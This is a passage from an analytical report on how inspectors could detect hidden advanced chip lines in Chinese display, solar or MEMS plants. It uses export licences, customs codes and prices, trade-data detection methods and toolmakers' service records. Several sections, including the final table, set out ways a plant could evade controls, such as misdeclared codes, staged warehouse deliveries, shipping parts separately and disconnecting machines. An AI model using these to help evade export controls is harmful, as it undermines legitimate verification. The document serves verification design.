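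The file would also state the end use. The plant might say that it wants to build tiny resonators from silicon-germanium. Researchers have done this, but with films made of many small crystals, which don't require epitaxy. A licensing officer who didn't know that might accept the answer without asking more questions. The seller must gather documents about the transaction and must not misrepresent or conceal facts, but it may repeat its customer's statements unless something suspicious obliges it to check them. The stated end use is usually the buyer's own claim, so it deserves less trust than the model number, which the seller knows first-hand.

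The application also gives the quantity and price, which help confirm the configuration because a reactor for plain silicon costs a different amount from one equipped for advanced transistors.

BIS shares the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can object. BIS normally refuses licences for Chinese plants that make advanced chips, but it considers the same tools case by case if its end-use rule for such plants doesn't apply. A plant can therefore improve its chances of approval by falsely claiming to make only MEMS devices. The tools reviewed case by case include the through-silicon via etchers that resemble MEMS etchers. Because honest MEMS plants apply for licences too, a file for one of these etchers would be weak evidence of logic chip production.

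An approved licence may carry conditions, such as a ban on resale or on making advanced chips with the machine. Breaking a condition violates the regulations even if the original sale was legal. An inspector could use the conditions as a checklist on site, because they are commitments about a particular machine.

An approved licence does not prove that the machine shipped, since the buyer may cancel. A refused application can be more informative, because if BIS denied a licence for the epitaxy machine, the plant still wanted it and may have looked for another supplier. A treaty body should therefore ask for refused and withdrawn applications as well as approvals.

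Licensing officers can also see combinations of orders that no single seller sees. If the MEMS plant orders an epitaxy tool from one company, a selective etcher from another and an overlay tool from a third, each company knows of only one odd order. BIS would know of all three, but only if each order needed a licence.

### Which tools need a licence

The United States controls some chipmaking tools for all of China and others for particular companies or plants. Tools on the bureau's list for advanced nodes only (code 3B001) need a licence for any Chinese buyer. Tools on the shared-use lists (codes 3B993 and 3B994) mainly need one if the buyer is one of certain chipmakers on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements, or if the seller has reason to know that the plant makes advanced chips.

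The table applies these rules to a Chinese MEMS plant that is on no list and has given the seller no cause for suspicion.

| Tool | US code | Does the sale need a US licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon-germanium epitaxy | 3B001 | Yes |
| Selective etcher for silicon-germanium | 3B001 | Yes |
| Older immersion scanner, such as ASML's NXT:1980i | 3B993 | Normally no, but the Netherlands requires one |
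| Inspection tool that finds defects of 21 nanometres or less | 3B993 | Normally no |
| Overlay tool built into a resist track | 3B993 | Normally no |
| Optical tool that measures three-dimensional structures | 3B994 | Normally no |
| Ordinary etcher, furnace or cleaning tool | A lower category | Normally no |

The US rules are poorly suited to catching a hidden logic line. They require a licence for the silicon-germanium etcher, which a line copying SMIC's 7-nanometre process could do without, but normally not for the overlay tool, which such a line would badly need and a MEMS plant would struggle to justify. Bureau of Industry and Security officials decided against a nationwide licence requirement for shared-use tools to spare older chip plants, but that leaves MEMS plants equally free to buy them.

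US rules also require a licence when a seller knows that a listed tool will make integrated circuits in a Chinese plant but does not know whether the plant makes advanced ones. A display or solar factory could avoid this requirement because it claims to make no integrated circuits.

### Red Flag 20 and the seller's duty to ask

US regulators rely heavily on sellers to notice orders that make no sense. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists signs that a buyer may be planning to divert a product. Red Flag 2 covers a product that does not fit the buyer's business, and its example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Red Flag 16, added in 2023, applies when a customer denies that it will make advanced chips but orders tools used mainly to make them.

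In December 2024 the bureau added eight more red flags, numbered 20 to 27. Four deal with questionable buyers or connected buildings, and two with requests to service questionable machines. Under Red Flag 26, sellers should presume that a foreign-made chipmaking tool is covered by the relevant US rules if it contains even one chip.

Red Flag 20 is the closest match to a hidden logic line. It applies when a non-advanced chip plant orders equipment designed for advanced nodes that, according to the guidance, "it would not need given its technology level." The guidance treats the order as a sign that the plant makes or intends to make advanced chips. The exporter must resolve the red flag before proceeding, as must a company that re-exports the tool from another country or transfers it within China.

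A sales engineer is likely to be the first to notice. One employee's knowledge can legally count as the whole company's, so under the guidance firms should have clear procedures for passing such information to a senior official. The company then asks the customer about the end use. For the epitaxy machine, it could ask which product needs the film, at what point in the process, on what size of wafer and with which other tools. A micro-OLED maker might convincingly explain an order for an overlay tool by describing its backplanes, but a solar company probably could not.

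After the inquiry the seller weighs all the information again. If the explanation holds up, it may proceed and apply for a licence where the rules require one. If doubts remain, it should, under the guidance, refrain from the sale or submit the facts to the bureau, usually in a licence application. A seller that ships anyway risks being found to have known of the violation. The bureau can also hold a company responsible for avoiding the facts, for example by telling its sales staff not to discuss end uses.

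A toolmaker can decline a suspicious order without telling anyone, and the plant can then try another supplier. If a MEMS plant asks for a machine and cannot explain why it needs it, the only record of this most revealing event might be in the toolmaker's emails. An agreement could close this gap in verification by requiring sellers to report orders they abandon for this reason.

If no Red Flag appears, the seller has no general duty to verify what the customer says. If the seller ignores one, the sale may break the law, but the bureau will find out only through a later investigation or a tip. Much depends on whether the seller knows the plant. A toolmaker that has supplied a MEMS factory for ten years can easily judge its technology level, but a new factory has no history to compare with the order.

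Red Flag 20 also leaves some room for argument. It refers to a fabrication facility, which describes a MEMS plant better than a solar plant, although Red Flag 2 would cover a solar company. Red Flag 20's example of advanced equipment is the group of tools that already need a licence for all of China. A seller could claim that an overlay tool from the shared-use list is not "designed for" advanced nodes, even though the bureau says such tools help older scanners make advanced chips.

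Toolmakers also have a financial reason to accept a plausible answer. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the five largest toolmakers earned $38 billion from China in 2024, or 39% of their worldwide revenue. That was 66% more than in 2022, when the total was about $23 billion.

### Buyers on no list

These sales are mostly legal, and the committee said it had not looked for illegal ones, so its report is a useful guide to how much trade can happen without a licence file. Four of the five toolmakers together earned 45% of their China revenue between 2022 and 2024 from companies that, when the committee wrote, were on a US restricted list or affiliated with a company on one. Licensing by company name could therefore have covered less than half of these sales. It actually covered a smaller share, because some of the companies were listed only after they had bought their tools. Two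 of the committee's three lists restrict investment or military contracts and do not themselves require export licences.

The committee's report argues for tighter controls, but its examples show how late companies can be listed. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers between 2022 and 2024, and the United States listed them only in December 2024. The committee suggests that Lam Research may have moved some sales from restricted companies to newer substitutes before the substitutes were also listed. The US list has since changed little. The law firm Miller & Chevalier counts 143 additions across all industries in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026 (*BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026).

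Putting a company on the Entity List does not always stop sales to it. The bureau listed SMIC in 2020 with a permissive licensing policy, then granted licences for chipmaking tools. The committee's findings do not establish that SMIC used the licensed tools to make its 7-nanometre chips, but an approval does not prove that officials had ruled out advanced production.

The committee found that ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024, which is consistent with the American Enterprise Institute's estimate of 70%. China also bought most of ASML's dry scanners in both 2023 and 2024.

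A listed chipmaker might instead buy through a subsidiary that makes displays or sensors. US law has traditionally treated a separate subsidiary as unlisted even if its parent is on the Entity List, as The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. In September 2025 the bureau issued its Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. The rule adds stakes together, so it would cover a factory owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. But the bureau suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and has extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

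Even if the rule returns, it will depend on ownership, not control. A listed chipmaker could hold 49% of a MEMS company and appoint its managers without bringing it under the rule. Two companies can also cooperate without either owning shares in the other, particularly where the same city government owns both or the state tells them to.

The House committee proposes requiring a licence for any tool sent anywhere in China that can process 300 mm wafers, and for other tools that China cannot easily replace. This would help verification much more than adding names to a list, because an overlay or inspection tool going to a MEMS plant would have a licence file whoever owned the plant. Licensing officers would also have more cases to judge, because tools for legitimate 300 mm sensor and micro-OLED lines would need licences too.

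### The warehouse rule

A licence file can also lack any record of a tool's movements between export and installation. US rules require a licence for some transfers within a foreign country, and define a transfer as a change of end use or end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in December 2024 that moving a tool from a warehouse to a plant is not a transfer if the plant was the intended end user when the tool left for China.

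A machine can sit in a warehouse for a year, then enter the named plant without a new application, because neither the user nor the use has changed. This appears to hold even if the bureau has put the plant's owner on the Entity List in the meantime, although American engineers might need a licence to install the machine there. The file need not record when the machine reached the production floor, except for sales under one licence exception that requires installation reports.

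Moving the machine to a different company's plant would be a transfer and could require a licence. But that trip would start from the same warehouse as a trip to the buyer's own plant, and the truck driver would not need a US permit for either. If a licence file gives a warehouse as the delivery address, an inspector should ask for proof of installation or ask to see the machine in its crate.

### Dutch and Japanese licences

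US files would leave out most scanners and many other machines, because the Dutch and Japanese governments license their own companies' tools. The United States claims authority over some foreign-made tools that depend on American technology. This rule covers tools from countries such as Malaysia and Israel but exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

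The Netherlands has the best licence coverage of scanners, the most telling tool. It keeps EUV scanners out of China and has required licences for advanced immersion scanners since 2023. Mint's *US-China tech war* reports that ASML said in January 2024 it expected no licences that year to ship the NXT:2000 and later models to China. Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* reports that in September 2024 the government extended the requirement to the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can make 7-nanometre-class chips.

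The Dutch requirement applies to the whole of China, so an NXT:1980i ordered by a MEMS plant needs a licence even if the plant is on no list. The application would stand out among those for chip plants. But the requirement does not cover dry scanners, so there would be no scanner licence on file for a line that used only dry machines.

Japan has required licences since July 2023 for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including some cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography tools. The rules do not name China, but sales there need individual licences, while sales to 42 friendly countries and regions follow a simpler procedure. As in the Netherlands, whether a sale needs a licence depends mainly on the tool. Both countries also restrict some tools for particular buyers, but the House committee says that no ally has matched the US restrictions on supplying listed companies with tools and services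 of all kinds. The sale of a Japanese etcher below the threshold would therefore produce no licence file if it went to a hidden line, and might produce none if it went to a known advanced plant.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for any buyer in China | Tools that serve only advanced nodes | EUV scanners and certain immersion models, among other tools | 23 types of equipment |
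| Extra rules for particular buyers | Broad, covering most US tools | Some specified tools | Some specified tools |
| Older immersion scanner for an unlisted MEMS plant | Leaves Dutch sales to the Netherlands | Licence for the NXT:1970i and 1980i | Depends on the model |

Congress may narrow these differences. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that licences would also cover repairs and software updates at designated Chinese plants. The servicing rules would not apply to a MEMS plant that had not been designated.

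The Dutch government rejects the bill and prefers to decide case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" in early December 2026, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cited Reuters. Congress had not passed the bill by then. A treaty body would depend on the same governments to share their files, and they disagree about who should control the sales.

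### Who may read the files

In the United States, BIS and the agencies that review applications can read licence files, and each applicant has its own file. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps the files from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees responsible for export controls can request the information but must normally keep it confidential. In 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released totals for licences to supply Huawei and SMIC. Enforcement papers are easier to obtain. For example, Centre Law Group's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* cites the order, settlement agreement and proposed charging letter from BIS's February 2026 case against Applied Materials.

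The national-interest exception might allow the Secretary to share a single file with a treaty body. Regular access would need a firmer legal basis, because a new Secretary could end sharing that relied on the exception. Congress could amend the 2018 act or pass a law to implement the treaty. Either could name the body as a lawful recipient, limit its use of the data and set penalties for leaks. Congress did something similar for chemical weapons in 1998, with a law that protected companies' confidential information but let the government pass it to international inspectors. The Netherlands and Japan would need their own legal authority, and toolmakers would want assurances that competitors could not learn their prices or customers' plans.

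A narrower request would be easier to agree on. The treaty body could give each licensing office a list of tools and the addresses of declared display, solar and MEMS plants, and ask only whether anyone had applied to send one of those tools to one of those plants. The answers would reveal no prices or process details. But a government might answer falsely to accuse a rival or protect its own exporters, so the body would need the right to see the full file after a positive answer and to check a sample of the negative ones.

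China could fairly object to relying on these files alone. An American plant needs no export licence to buy an American etcher, so the system would expose Chinese purchases and miss many American ones. An agreement binding both countries could instead require every declared plant to hand over its purchase contracts and any end-use statements it had signed. The licensing offices would then confirm the documents they already held, and toolmakers would have to declare domestic sales separately.

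## What customs data would show

If a MEMS plant in China buys an overlay tool that needs no export licence, the customs declarations may be the only government records of the sale. But customs services collect this information to charge taxes and compile trade statistics, so they sort machines by function with little regard to performance, and a tool for making 3-nanometre processors can have the same customs code as one for making solar cells.

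### What the codes separate

Most countries classify goods under the Harmonised System, which gives each product a code whose first six digits are the same everywhere. Countries can add digits of their own. In the official text, the World Customs Organization's *Système harmonisé*, heading 8486 covers machines used "solely or principally" to make semiconductor wafers, semiconductor devices, integrated circuits or flat panel displays. Its subheadings are:

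- 8486.10 for machines that make silicon crystals and wafers
- 8486.20 for machines that make semiconductor devices and integrated circuits
- 8486.30 for machines that make flat panel displays
- 8486.40 for certain other machines, mainly for making photomasks and for assembling and handling chips
- 8486.90 for parts and accessories

Solar and MEMS tools have no subheading of their own. In the US tariff schedule, published by the US International Trade Commission (USITC), a note to the heading extends "semiconductor devices" to photosensitive devices and LEDs. Solar cells are photosensitive devices, so the machines that make them belong in 8486.20. MEMS tools belong there too, because since 2022 the definition of semiconductor devices has included sensors and actuators built on semiconductor material.

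A solar plant's coating machine, a MEMS plant's etcher and a logic plant's immersion scanner therefore all enter a country under 8486.20, so an inspector could not use the six-digit code to tell whether a solar or MEMS plant had started buying tools for logic chips. Only a display maker's purchases would change code. If a panel plant that had always imported under 8486.30 began importing under 8486.20, an inspector would have good reason to ask why, though a micro-OLED maker could answer that it builds its screens on silicon wafers.

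This overlap also affects total figures for chip equipment. According to Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, China imported $27.4 billion of equipment for making integrated circuits in 2023, excluding equipment for making wafers and displays. If that figure is the total for HS code 8486.20, as the exclusions suggest, it includes imported solar and MEMS tools.

A search of heading 8486 alone would miss most metrology tools. Optical instruments that inspect wafers fall under chapter 90, which covers measuring and optical instruments, and electron microscopes have a separate heading there. Among the tools that an unlisted plant can buy without a US licence, overlay tools are some of the strongest signs of logic production, so a search should include the chapter 90 codes.

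### What the finer Chinese lines add

China extends the codes to eight digits. According to an English copy on the website HTSHub, the Chinese tariff divides 8486.20 by process and has a similar set of lines for display tools under 8486.30. The table matches the main chip lines with the tools discussed earlier.

| Chinese line | What it covers | Suspicious tool it could contain | Ordinary tools in the same line |
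|---|---|---|---|
| 8486.20.21 | Chemical vapour deposition | Silicon-germanium epitaxy | Solar coating machines, MEMS deposition tools |
| 8486.20.29 | Other film deposition | Possibly atomic layer deposition for high-k gates | Possibly solar machines for aluminium oxide |
| 8486.20.31 | Lithography steppers | None | Steppers for MEMS and chip packaging |
| 8486.20.39 | Other projection lithography | Immersion scanners | Dry scanners and older machines |
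| 8486.20.41 | Plasma dry etchers | Dry versions of the silicon-germanium etcher | Deep etchers for MEMS |

The extra digits help most with lithography. Solar plants normally have no scanner, so any import by a solar company under 8486.20.39 would be hard to explain. The deposition and etching lines help much less. Epitaxy is a form of chemical vapour deposition, so a reactor that grows silicon-germanium has the same code as the machines that put anti-reflective coatings on solar cells.

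Some Chinese customs codes have ten digits. The entry *制造半导体器件或集成电路用的 I 线光刻机* on HSCIQ, a Chinese customs-code website, gives 8486.20.39.10 as the code for i-line lithography machines other than steppers. JCtrans, a logistics website, lists 8486.20.39.50 for EUV scanners. The codes between these two probably cover the intermediate wavelengths, and one of them may be for immersion scanners alone. Both websites reproduce the codes unofficially, so an inspector would need to check the current official list.

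China's customs service splits tariff lines into ten-digit codes when a tax policy covers only some of the goods in them, and importers must use the longer codes in their declarations, according to the General Administration of Customs of China's *关于执行 2026 年关税调整方案及有关事宜的公告* (2025), a notice on the 2026 tariff. The public statistics generally stop at eight digits. A treaty body with access to the declarations could therefore separate types of scanner that outside analysts see only as a combined total.

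### Value per machine

Statistics for a customs line usually give the number of machines and their total value. Dividing the value by the number gives the average price, which can reveal an immersion scanner because these cost much more than the lithography machines a MEMS plant buys.

Suppose a country imports 20 lithography machines in a month at €5 million each. One more machine at €65 million, a plausible price for an immersion scanner, raises the average from €5.0 million to €7.9 million. An analyst would notice the jump. Now suppose the country imports ten machines at €65 million and 50 at €5 million. Adding the same scanner raises the average only from €15.0 million to €15.8 million. The general formula is:

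change in average = (price of the extra machine − old average) ÷ (old number of machines + 1)

The signal weakens as the number of machines grows, and more so if many of them are already expensive. Both problems affect China's figures. In November 2023 China imported 16 Dutch lithography systems for $762.7 million, compared with 21 for $672.5 million in October, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*. The average price rose by almost half, from $32 million to $48 million. The newspaper took this as a sign that Chinese firms were still obtaining more advanced machines.

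One more $70 million scanner would have raised the November average by about $1.3 million. Analysts could not detect that when the average changed by an ordinary-looking $16 million between the two months. The average can also drift for months. *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*, from Tom's Hardware, puts it at $10 million in May 2023 and more than $30 million by early 2024, when buyers were stocking up ahead of export controls.

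An expensive scanner is easier to detect in a smaller trade flow. China imported 42 lithography systems from all countries in November 2023 for $816.8 million. The 26 that were not Dutch accounted for only $54.1 million, or about $2 million each. Fifteen came from Japan, and TechNode's *China's chip making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023) reports that second-hand dealers in other countries supplied the remaining 11. One $70 million scanner among the 26 would have more than doubled their average price, so a Japanese immersion scanner would stand out. An ASML machine from a dealer in a third country might not, because Chinese statistics normally attribute imports to the country of manufacture, and a correctly declared machine would be counted in the Dutch total.

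Weight could provide another check, because importers must declare both the number of lithography machines and their weight in kilograms under the Chinese tariff. An immersion scanner weighs tens of tonnes, so a buyer who declared it as a cheap older machine would have to explain its weight or understate that too. The airline or shipping company would have its own record of the weight because it charges by weight.

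Comparing prices works poorly for tools other than scanners. Many etching and deposition machines cost $5–10 million no matter what kind of plant buys them, and the price of an epitaxy reactor depends as much on its number of chambers as on the film it grows. An analyst might be able to compare prices when the full declaration is available and the model is known, but a monthly average would be of little use.

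### What the public can see

Analysts outside government can see China's monthly import totals by customs line and country, and sometimes by the province where the importer is registered. Li Panpan, writing for the chip-industry news service JW Insights, used provincial figures to trace $14.5 billion of imports of Dutch lithography machines between 2015 and 2022. The 690 machines went to importers in 16 provinces and cities, led by Jiangsu with 24.5% of the value.

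Provincial figures make the value-per-machine method far more useful. Those 690 machines amount to about seven a month nationwide, so in a typical month many provinces would have imported one or none. When a province imports only one machine, the average price is that machine's price. An immersion scanner imported by a company in a province with no declared chip plant would be easy to spot even in public data.

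But the company that imports a machine may be registered far from the plant that uses it. An import agent in Shanghai could buy a scanner for a factory in a neighbouring province, and the statistics would list it under Shanghai, where several chip plants could plausibly have ordered it. Rapid growth in imports also makes single machines harder to pick out. Digitimes counts 176 Dutch lithography machines imported in 2023, or nearly 15 a month, compared with 78 in all of 2022.

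When few machines are shipped, statistics offices may also withhold the most revealing figures. Versino, Cojazzi and Contini explain in *Understanding nuclear trade*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the EU and a number of other countries treat trade data as confidential if they would identify a company, for instance by revealing the value of a single shipment. The published figures also give no range of prices, so an analyst cannot tell ten similar machines from nine cheap ones and an expensive one.

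The importer's name is on the declaration but not in the public statistics. The shipment records that data firms sell in some countries may include it. According to Versino and colleagues, these records can contain the customs code, a written description, the quantity, value, date, port and names of the parties. Coverage varies widely. When they surveyed the data services, those for Spain, the UK and the US covered only imports.

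Commercial shipping databases are a poor substitute for customs statistics on chipmaking tools, because many of them rely on the cargo lists that ships file with customs. The US customs service, for example, releases data from ships' cargo lists but not from those of aircraft. But toolmakers often send delicate and expensive machines by air. A photograph in NL Times' *ASML sold chip machine parts to Chinese military & quantum research institutes* shows a container for ASML's EUV equipment being loaded onto an aircraft in May 2021. Importers must still declare air shipments, so these appear in customs statistics even if they are missing from the databases.

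Public tender notices and lists of companies that qualify for import-duty relief could also name buyers. A tender notice, in which a plant invites toolmakers to bid, has to identify the buyer so that they can respond, but the owner of a secret line would have little reason to publish one. A plant could also stay off the duty-relief lists, because it does not need relief to import most of these machines into China. The normal duty on plasma etchers is zero, according to Treayo's *What is the China import tariff for HS 84862041*, and Treayo gives the same rate for chemical vapour deposition tools. Importers pay 13% value-added tax on both.

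A treaty body would need customs data that the public can't see. The most useful would be individual declarations under 8486.20 and the chapter 90 inspection codes, with importers' names and delivery addresses, which it could compare with a list of declared non-logic plants. It could ask about every import under 8486.20 by a display plant, but for solar and MEMS plants it would have to concentrate on the tariff lines for lithography and read the written descriptions of everything else.

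### Wrong codes, low prices and scattered parts

All of this depends on accurate declarations, and customs services check few of them. Nelson, who has worked as a trade analyst for the US Commerce Department and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), notes in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods* that traders choose their own customs codes with little oversight. They sometimes choose a wrong code by mistake, and sometimes on purpose to avoid taxes or licences. Nelson adds that many customs services look for wrong codes mainly to recover unpaid duty.

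Customs officers have little reason to check the codes of chipmaking tools. If a deposition tool and an etcher both enter China free of duty, declaring one as the other costs the treasury nothing. An officer looking for lost revenue would worry more about an understated price, which reduces the value-added tax.

A display plant could hide an immersion scanner by declaring it under 8486.30 as an exposure machine for flat panels, which would keep it out of the tariff lines for chipmaking equipment. The price may not reveal it, because the largest display exposure machines are also very expensive. The country of origin might, because Canon and Nikon, the main makers of exposure machines for large glass, are both Japanese, so a Dutch machine declared for display lithography would look odd.

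The plant could instead import the scanner as parts. A scanner is shipped in many crates. China has a separate code for parts of lithography equipment, as Treayo's *What is the China import tariff for HS 8486909910* shows. The Harmonised System's rules treat an unassembled machine as complete if its parts arrive together. But if they arrived in ten consignments over several months, customs officers might accept each consignment as spare parts, and the number of machines recorded under the lithography codes would not rise. Recorded imports of parts would rise by €65 million, which an analyst could easily attribute to maintenance of the hundreds of scanners already in China.

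Comparing the two countries' records can expose this kind of deception, because a false declaration in China does not change what the seller declared in the Netherlands. Economists call the paired figures mirror statistics, and customs services use them to find goods whose value drops between export and import. The original declarations are best for comparing records of a single machine, because the two countries' tariff codes match only to six digits, a level that groups scanners with every other chip tool.

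Import and export figures rarely match exactly, even when both are reported honestly. A machine that leaves in November may arrive in December, and import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not. Li Panpan compared China's imports of Dutch lithography equipment with ASML's reported sales in China over the same eight years, $15.2 billion, and found a difference of less than 5%. This is strong evidence that the totals are broadly accurate, particularly because the two figures come from different sources. The difference was still $724 million, enough to buy nine to thirteen immersion scanners at the American Enterprise Institute's estimated prices. It could be due to timing, because companies and customs services record transactions at different times, but it is also large enough to include the scanners for a small hidden production line.

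A government running a secret line would also control the customs service that collects the import records. It could order officials to remove a declaration or stop publishing provincial figures. The exporting country's records are therefore more trustworthy for verification, but they identify only the buyer the seller knew about, which might be an intermediary.

### Tests of trade data as a detector

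Nuclear inspectors have dealt with broad customs codes for longer than people concerned with AI chips have. The IAEA uses trade data to help check what states report about their nuclear exports, and the Joint Research Centre built it a program called The Big Table, which links items on export control lists to customs codes. The links are rarely one-to-one, because a controlled item may have several possible codes and each code usually covers many uncontrolled goods.

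Versino and colleagues tried to narrow one of these codes by price. They chose pressure transducers, which measure gas pressure in uranium enrichment plants and are also used in chipmaking. The controlled type shares code 9026.20 with ordinary pressure gauges but costs about $1,000, more than common gauges and less than the most elaborate instruments. They plotted two years of monthly exports to one unnamed country, then kept only the months in which a supplier's average price was between $800 and $1,200. This left a small set of transactions worth investigating.

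The experiment did not establish that the remaining shipments contained controlled transducers, and the researchers proposed the price filter only as a reason to ask questions. The filter would probably work better for immersion scanners, which cost tens of millions of dollars each. Apart from newer dry scanners, few other tools in the lithography lines have similar prices. It would work worse for a silicon-germanium etcher, which is priced in the same range as many other etchers.

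Chatelus and Heine (2016), in *Rating Correlations Between Customs Codes and Export Control Lists*, developed a way to grade individual entries in the EU's table matching customs codes to controlled goods. They concluded that customs codes and control lists differ in scope and purpose, so a better table could reduce the mismatch but not remove it.

The *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* scores each customs code by combining the likelihood that trade under it involves a controlled item with the likelihood that such an item indicates nuclear use, and it includes only the highest-scoring codes. A similar score for hidden logic lines would rank China's EUV code at the top, since anything imported under it would be an EUV scanner, which has no use in a display, solar or MEMS plant. The code for plasma etchers would score low on both counts. The latest edition (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2026)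 still carries the warning that its codes include non-nuclear goods, and the European Commission's *Strategic Trade Atlas* has a similar caveat about military and dual-use goods. Both atlases map trade between countries, so they could show which countries to look at but could not identify a plant.

Nelson proposes training a program to recognize controlled shipments. A customs service would collect past exports that carried a particular control number and note which customs codes the exporters had used. It would add ordinary shipments under those codes, then train the program on both groups using quantity, weight, value, code and destination. Because controlled shipments are rare, the method balances the groups by creating artificial examples that resemble the real controlled shipments. The program is a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and takes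 a majority vote. The service would test it on shipments left out of the training data.

Nelson describes the proposal as a theoretical exercise and did not try it on real data. The main difficulty would be that imports for a hidden logic line are so rare. About 2.7% of US exports by value went out under a government licence in 2018, and these imports would be far rarer. Suppose a country imports 10,000 chipmaking tools a year, ten of them for the line, and the program flags 95% of those ten and 5% of the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the right tools and about 500 others, so only about one flagged tool in fifty would be for the line.

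Adding the plant's declared product to the customs data would help more than improving the program. Immersion scanners are normal imports for China but not for its solar companies, and a program given only the value, weight and destination country would treat a solar company's scanner like any other.

### Scanner parts in Russia

The closest precedent for finding chip production through customs data is a press investigation of Russia. The Moscow Times' *Russian Firms Bought Dutch Microchip-Making Machine Parts via China* (2024) reports that the Dutch newspaper Trouw searched Russian customs data for parts for ASML machines. Trouw found that small Russian importers had bought them through Chinese intermediaries at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bypasses sanctions and obtains spare parts* identifies the machine as the PAS 5500, an old model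 that many MEMS plants still use.

The sales went ahead despite European sanctions on supplying electronics to Russia. ASML told Trouw that it had complied with all sanctions and had shipped nothing to Russia in years, according to NL Times' *Russia using old ASML machines to make microchips for weapons*. The company's recent sales records would therefore not show these sales. Reuters' *Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw* (2024) reports that the parts came from secondary markets and that the old machines could make analogue chips for drones.

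Trouw found evidence of machines that were probably still running years after they entered the country. A plant needs parts for as long as it uses a scanner, so imports of parts can reveal a machine that arrived before anyone was monitoring imports. *Evidence of rudimentary Russian chip manufacturing operations surfaces*, an article in the Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips, took the purchases as a sign of one or more active production lines but noted that there was little direct evidence. Dealers may also have bought parts to hold in stock. The records did not establish how many ASML machines Russia has, and the importers were trading firms, whose names do not identify the plants.

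Trouw could run the search because it had records of individual shipments. China's public statistics would show only a monthly total for lithography parts. Russian importers also had no obvious reason to disguise the parts from their own customs service, but a state hiding a production line from inspectors would have one.

If inspectors had similar records from China, they would still have to identify which machine each part fits. A PAS 5500 component at a MEMS plant would be routine maintenance. A part of the system that holds water beneath the lens fits only an immersion scanner, so the operator of a plant that ordered one would have to explain where the scanner was.

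## What vendors' installation and service records would show

When a plant orders a part for an immersion scanner's water system, customs may record only "lithography parts". The toolmaker usually knows which scanner the part is for, because it needs the serial number to send the right version. Two scanners of the same model can differ after years of upgrades. Toolmakers keep these details to plan and bill for repairs, so they often have a better history of a machine than any government does.

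### From the site survey to the last repair

Suppose ASML sells an immersion scanner to a Chinese chip plant. Before delivery, its engineers check whether the floor is steady enough, whether the plant can supply the right power, cooling and purified water, and how movers will get the machine from the loading dock to the cleanroom. Their survey report links the order to a particular room before the machine arrives. If the plant cancels the order, the survey is still evidence that it wanted a scanner there, so an inspector should also ask for surveys that didn't lead to a sale.

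Specialist movers called riggers bring the crates into the cleanroom. They often work for a contractor, whose job sheets and insurance papers can confirm the toolmaker's delivery record. Installing a scanner commonly takes months. Engineers assemble its modules, align the optics, connect it to the resist track and expose test wafers. A few engineers can install a simple etcher or furnace much faster.

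These qualification tests can reveal more about the buyer's plans than the purchase order does. The engineers measure how fast the scanner handles wafers, how well it holds focus and how accurately it aligns one exposure with another. If a buyer has declared 28-nanometre production but keeps the engineers on site until the scanner aligns exposures far better than such chips require, the qualification report would be a good reason to ask about 7-nanometre chips. A careful buyer could avoid leaving this evidence by accepting the ordinary result and tuning the machine later.

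After qualification, engineers return for repairs and upgrades, and some work at the plant permanently. Their service reports normally cover only the tool they worked on, so an engineer who comes to fix an etcher at a MEMS plant might walk past another company's overlay tool and not record it. Plants also restrict where visitors may go, to protect their processes from competitors.

Orders for spare parts can show how heavily a plant uses a machine. Parts of the laser that supplies a deep-ultraviolet scanner's light wear out with use, so a busy production line replaces them more often than a laboratory does. A solar company that claimed to use its scanner for occasional research would have trouble explaining why it needed laser parts as often as a chip factory.

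Two scanners that look identical on a customs form may run different software. In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that a software key, which unlocks a program or a function of a machine, has the same export classification as whatever it unlocks. This includes keys that renew an existing licence. The same rule restricted software that helps older scanners with multi-patterning, according to Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute. If a plant that had declared only older chips requested such software, the request would be suspicious even if the plant's scanner was not.

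Many machines can also send data to the toolmaker over a network so engineers can diagnose faults remotely. Chip plants often limit these connections because the data could reveal process secrets, so an offline machine is not suspicious in itself unless the plant had agreed to keep it connected.

| Record | What the toolmaker learns | What would look wrong at a MEMS plant | How the plant could avoid leaving it |
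|---|---|---|---|
| Site survey | The room and its supplies | A room prepared for an immersion scanner | Prepare the room without the toolmaker |
| Installation and qualification report | Serial number, address and performance | Alignment far better than MEMS needs | Take over a machine installed elsewhere |
| Spare-part orders | The model, and how heavily it runs | Parts that fit only immersion scanners | Order through another plant |
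| Software orders | Which functions the plant uses | Multi-patterning functions | Use locally written software |
| Remote connection | Whether the machine is running | A scanner that should be at another site | Disconnect it |

Most of the methods in the last column need help from another plant or from engineers who can do the toolmaker's job. The burden on the operator depends on how much support the machine requires from the toolmaker.

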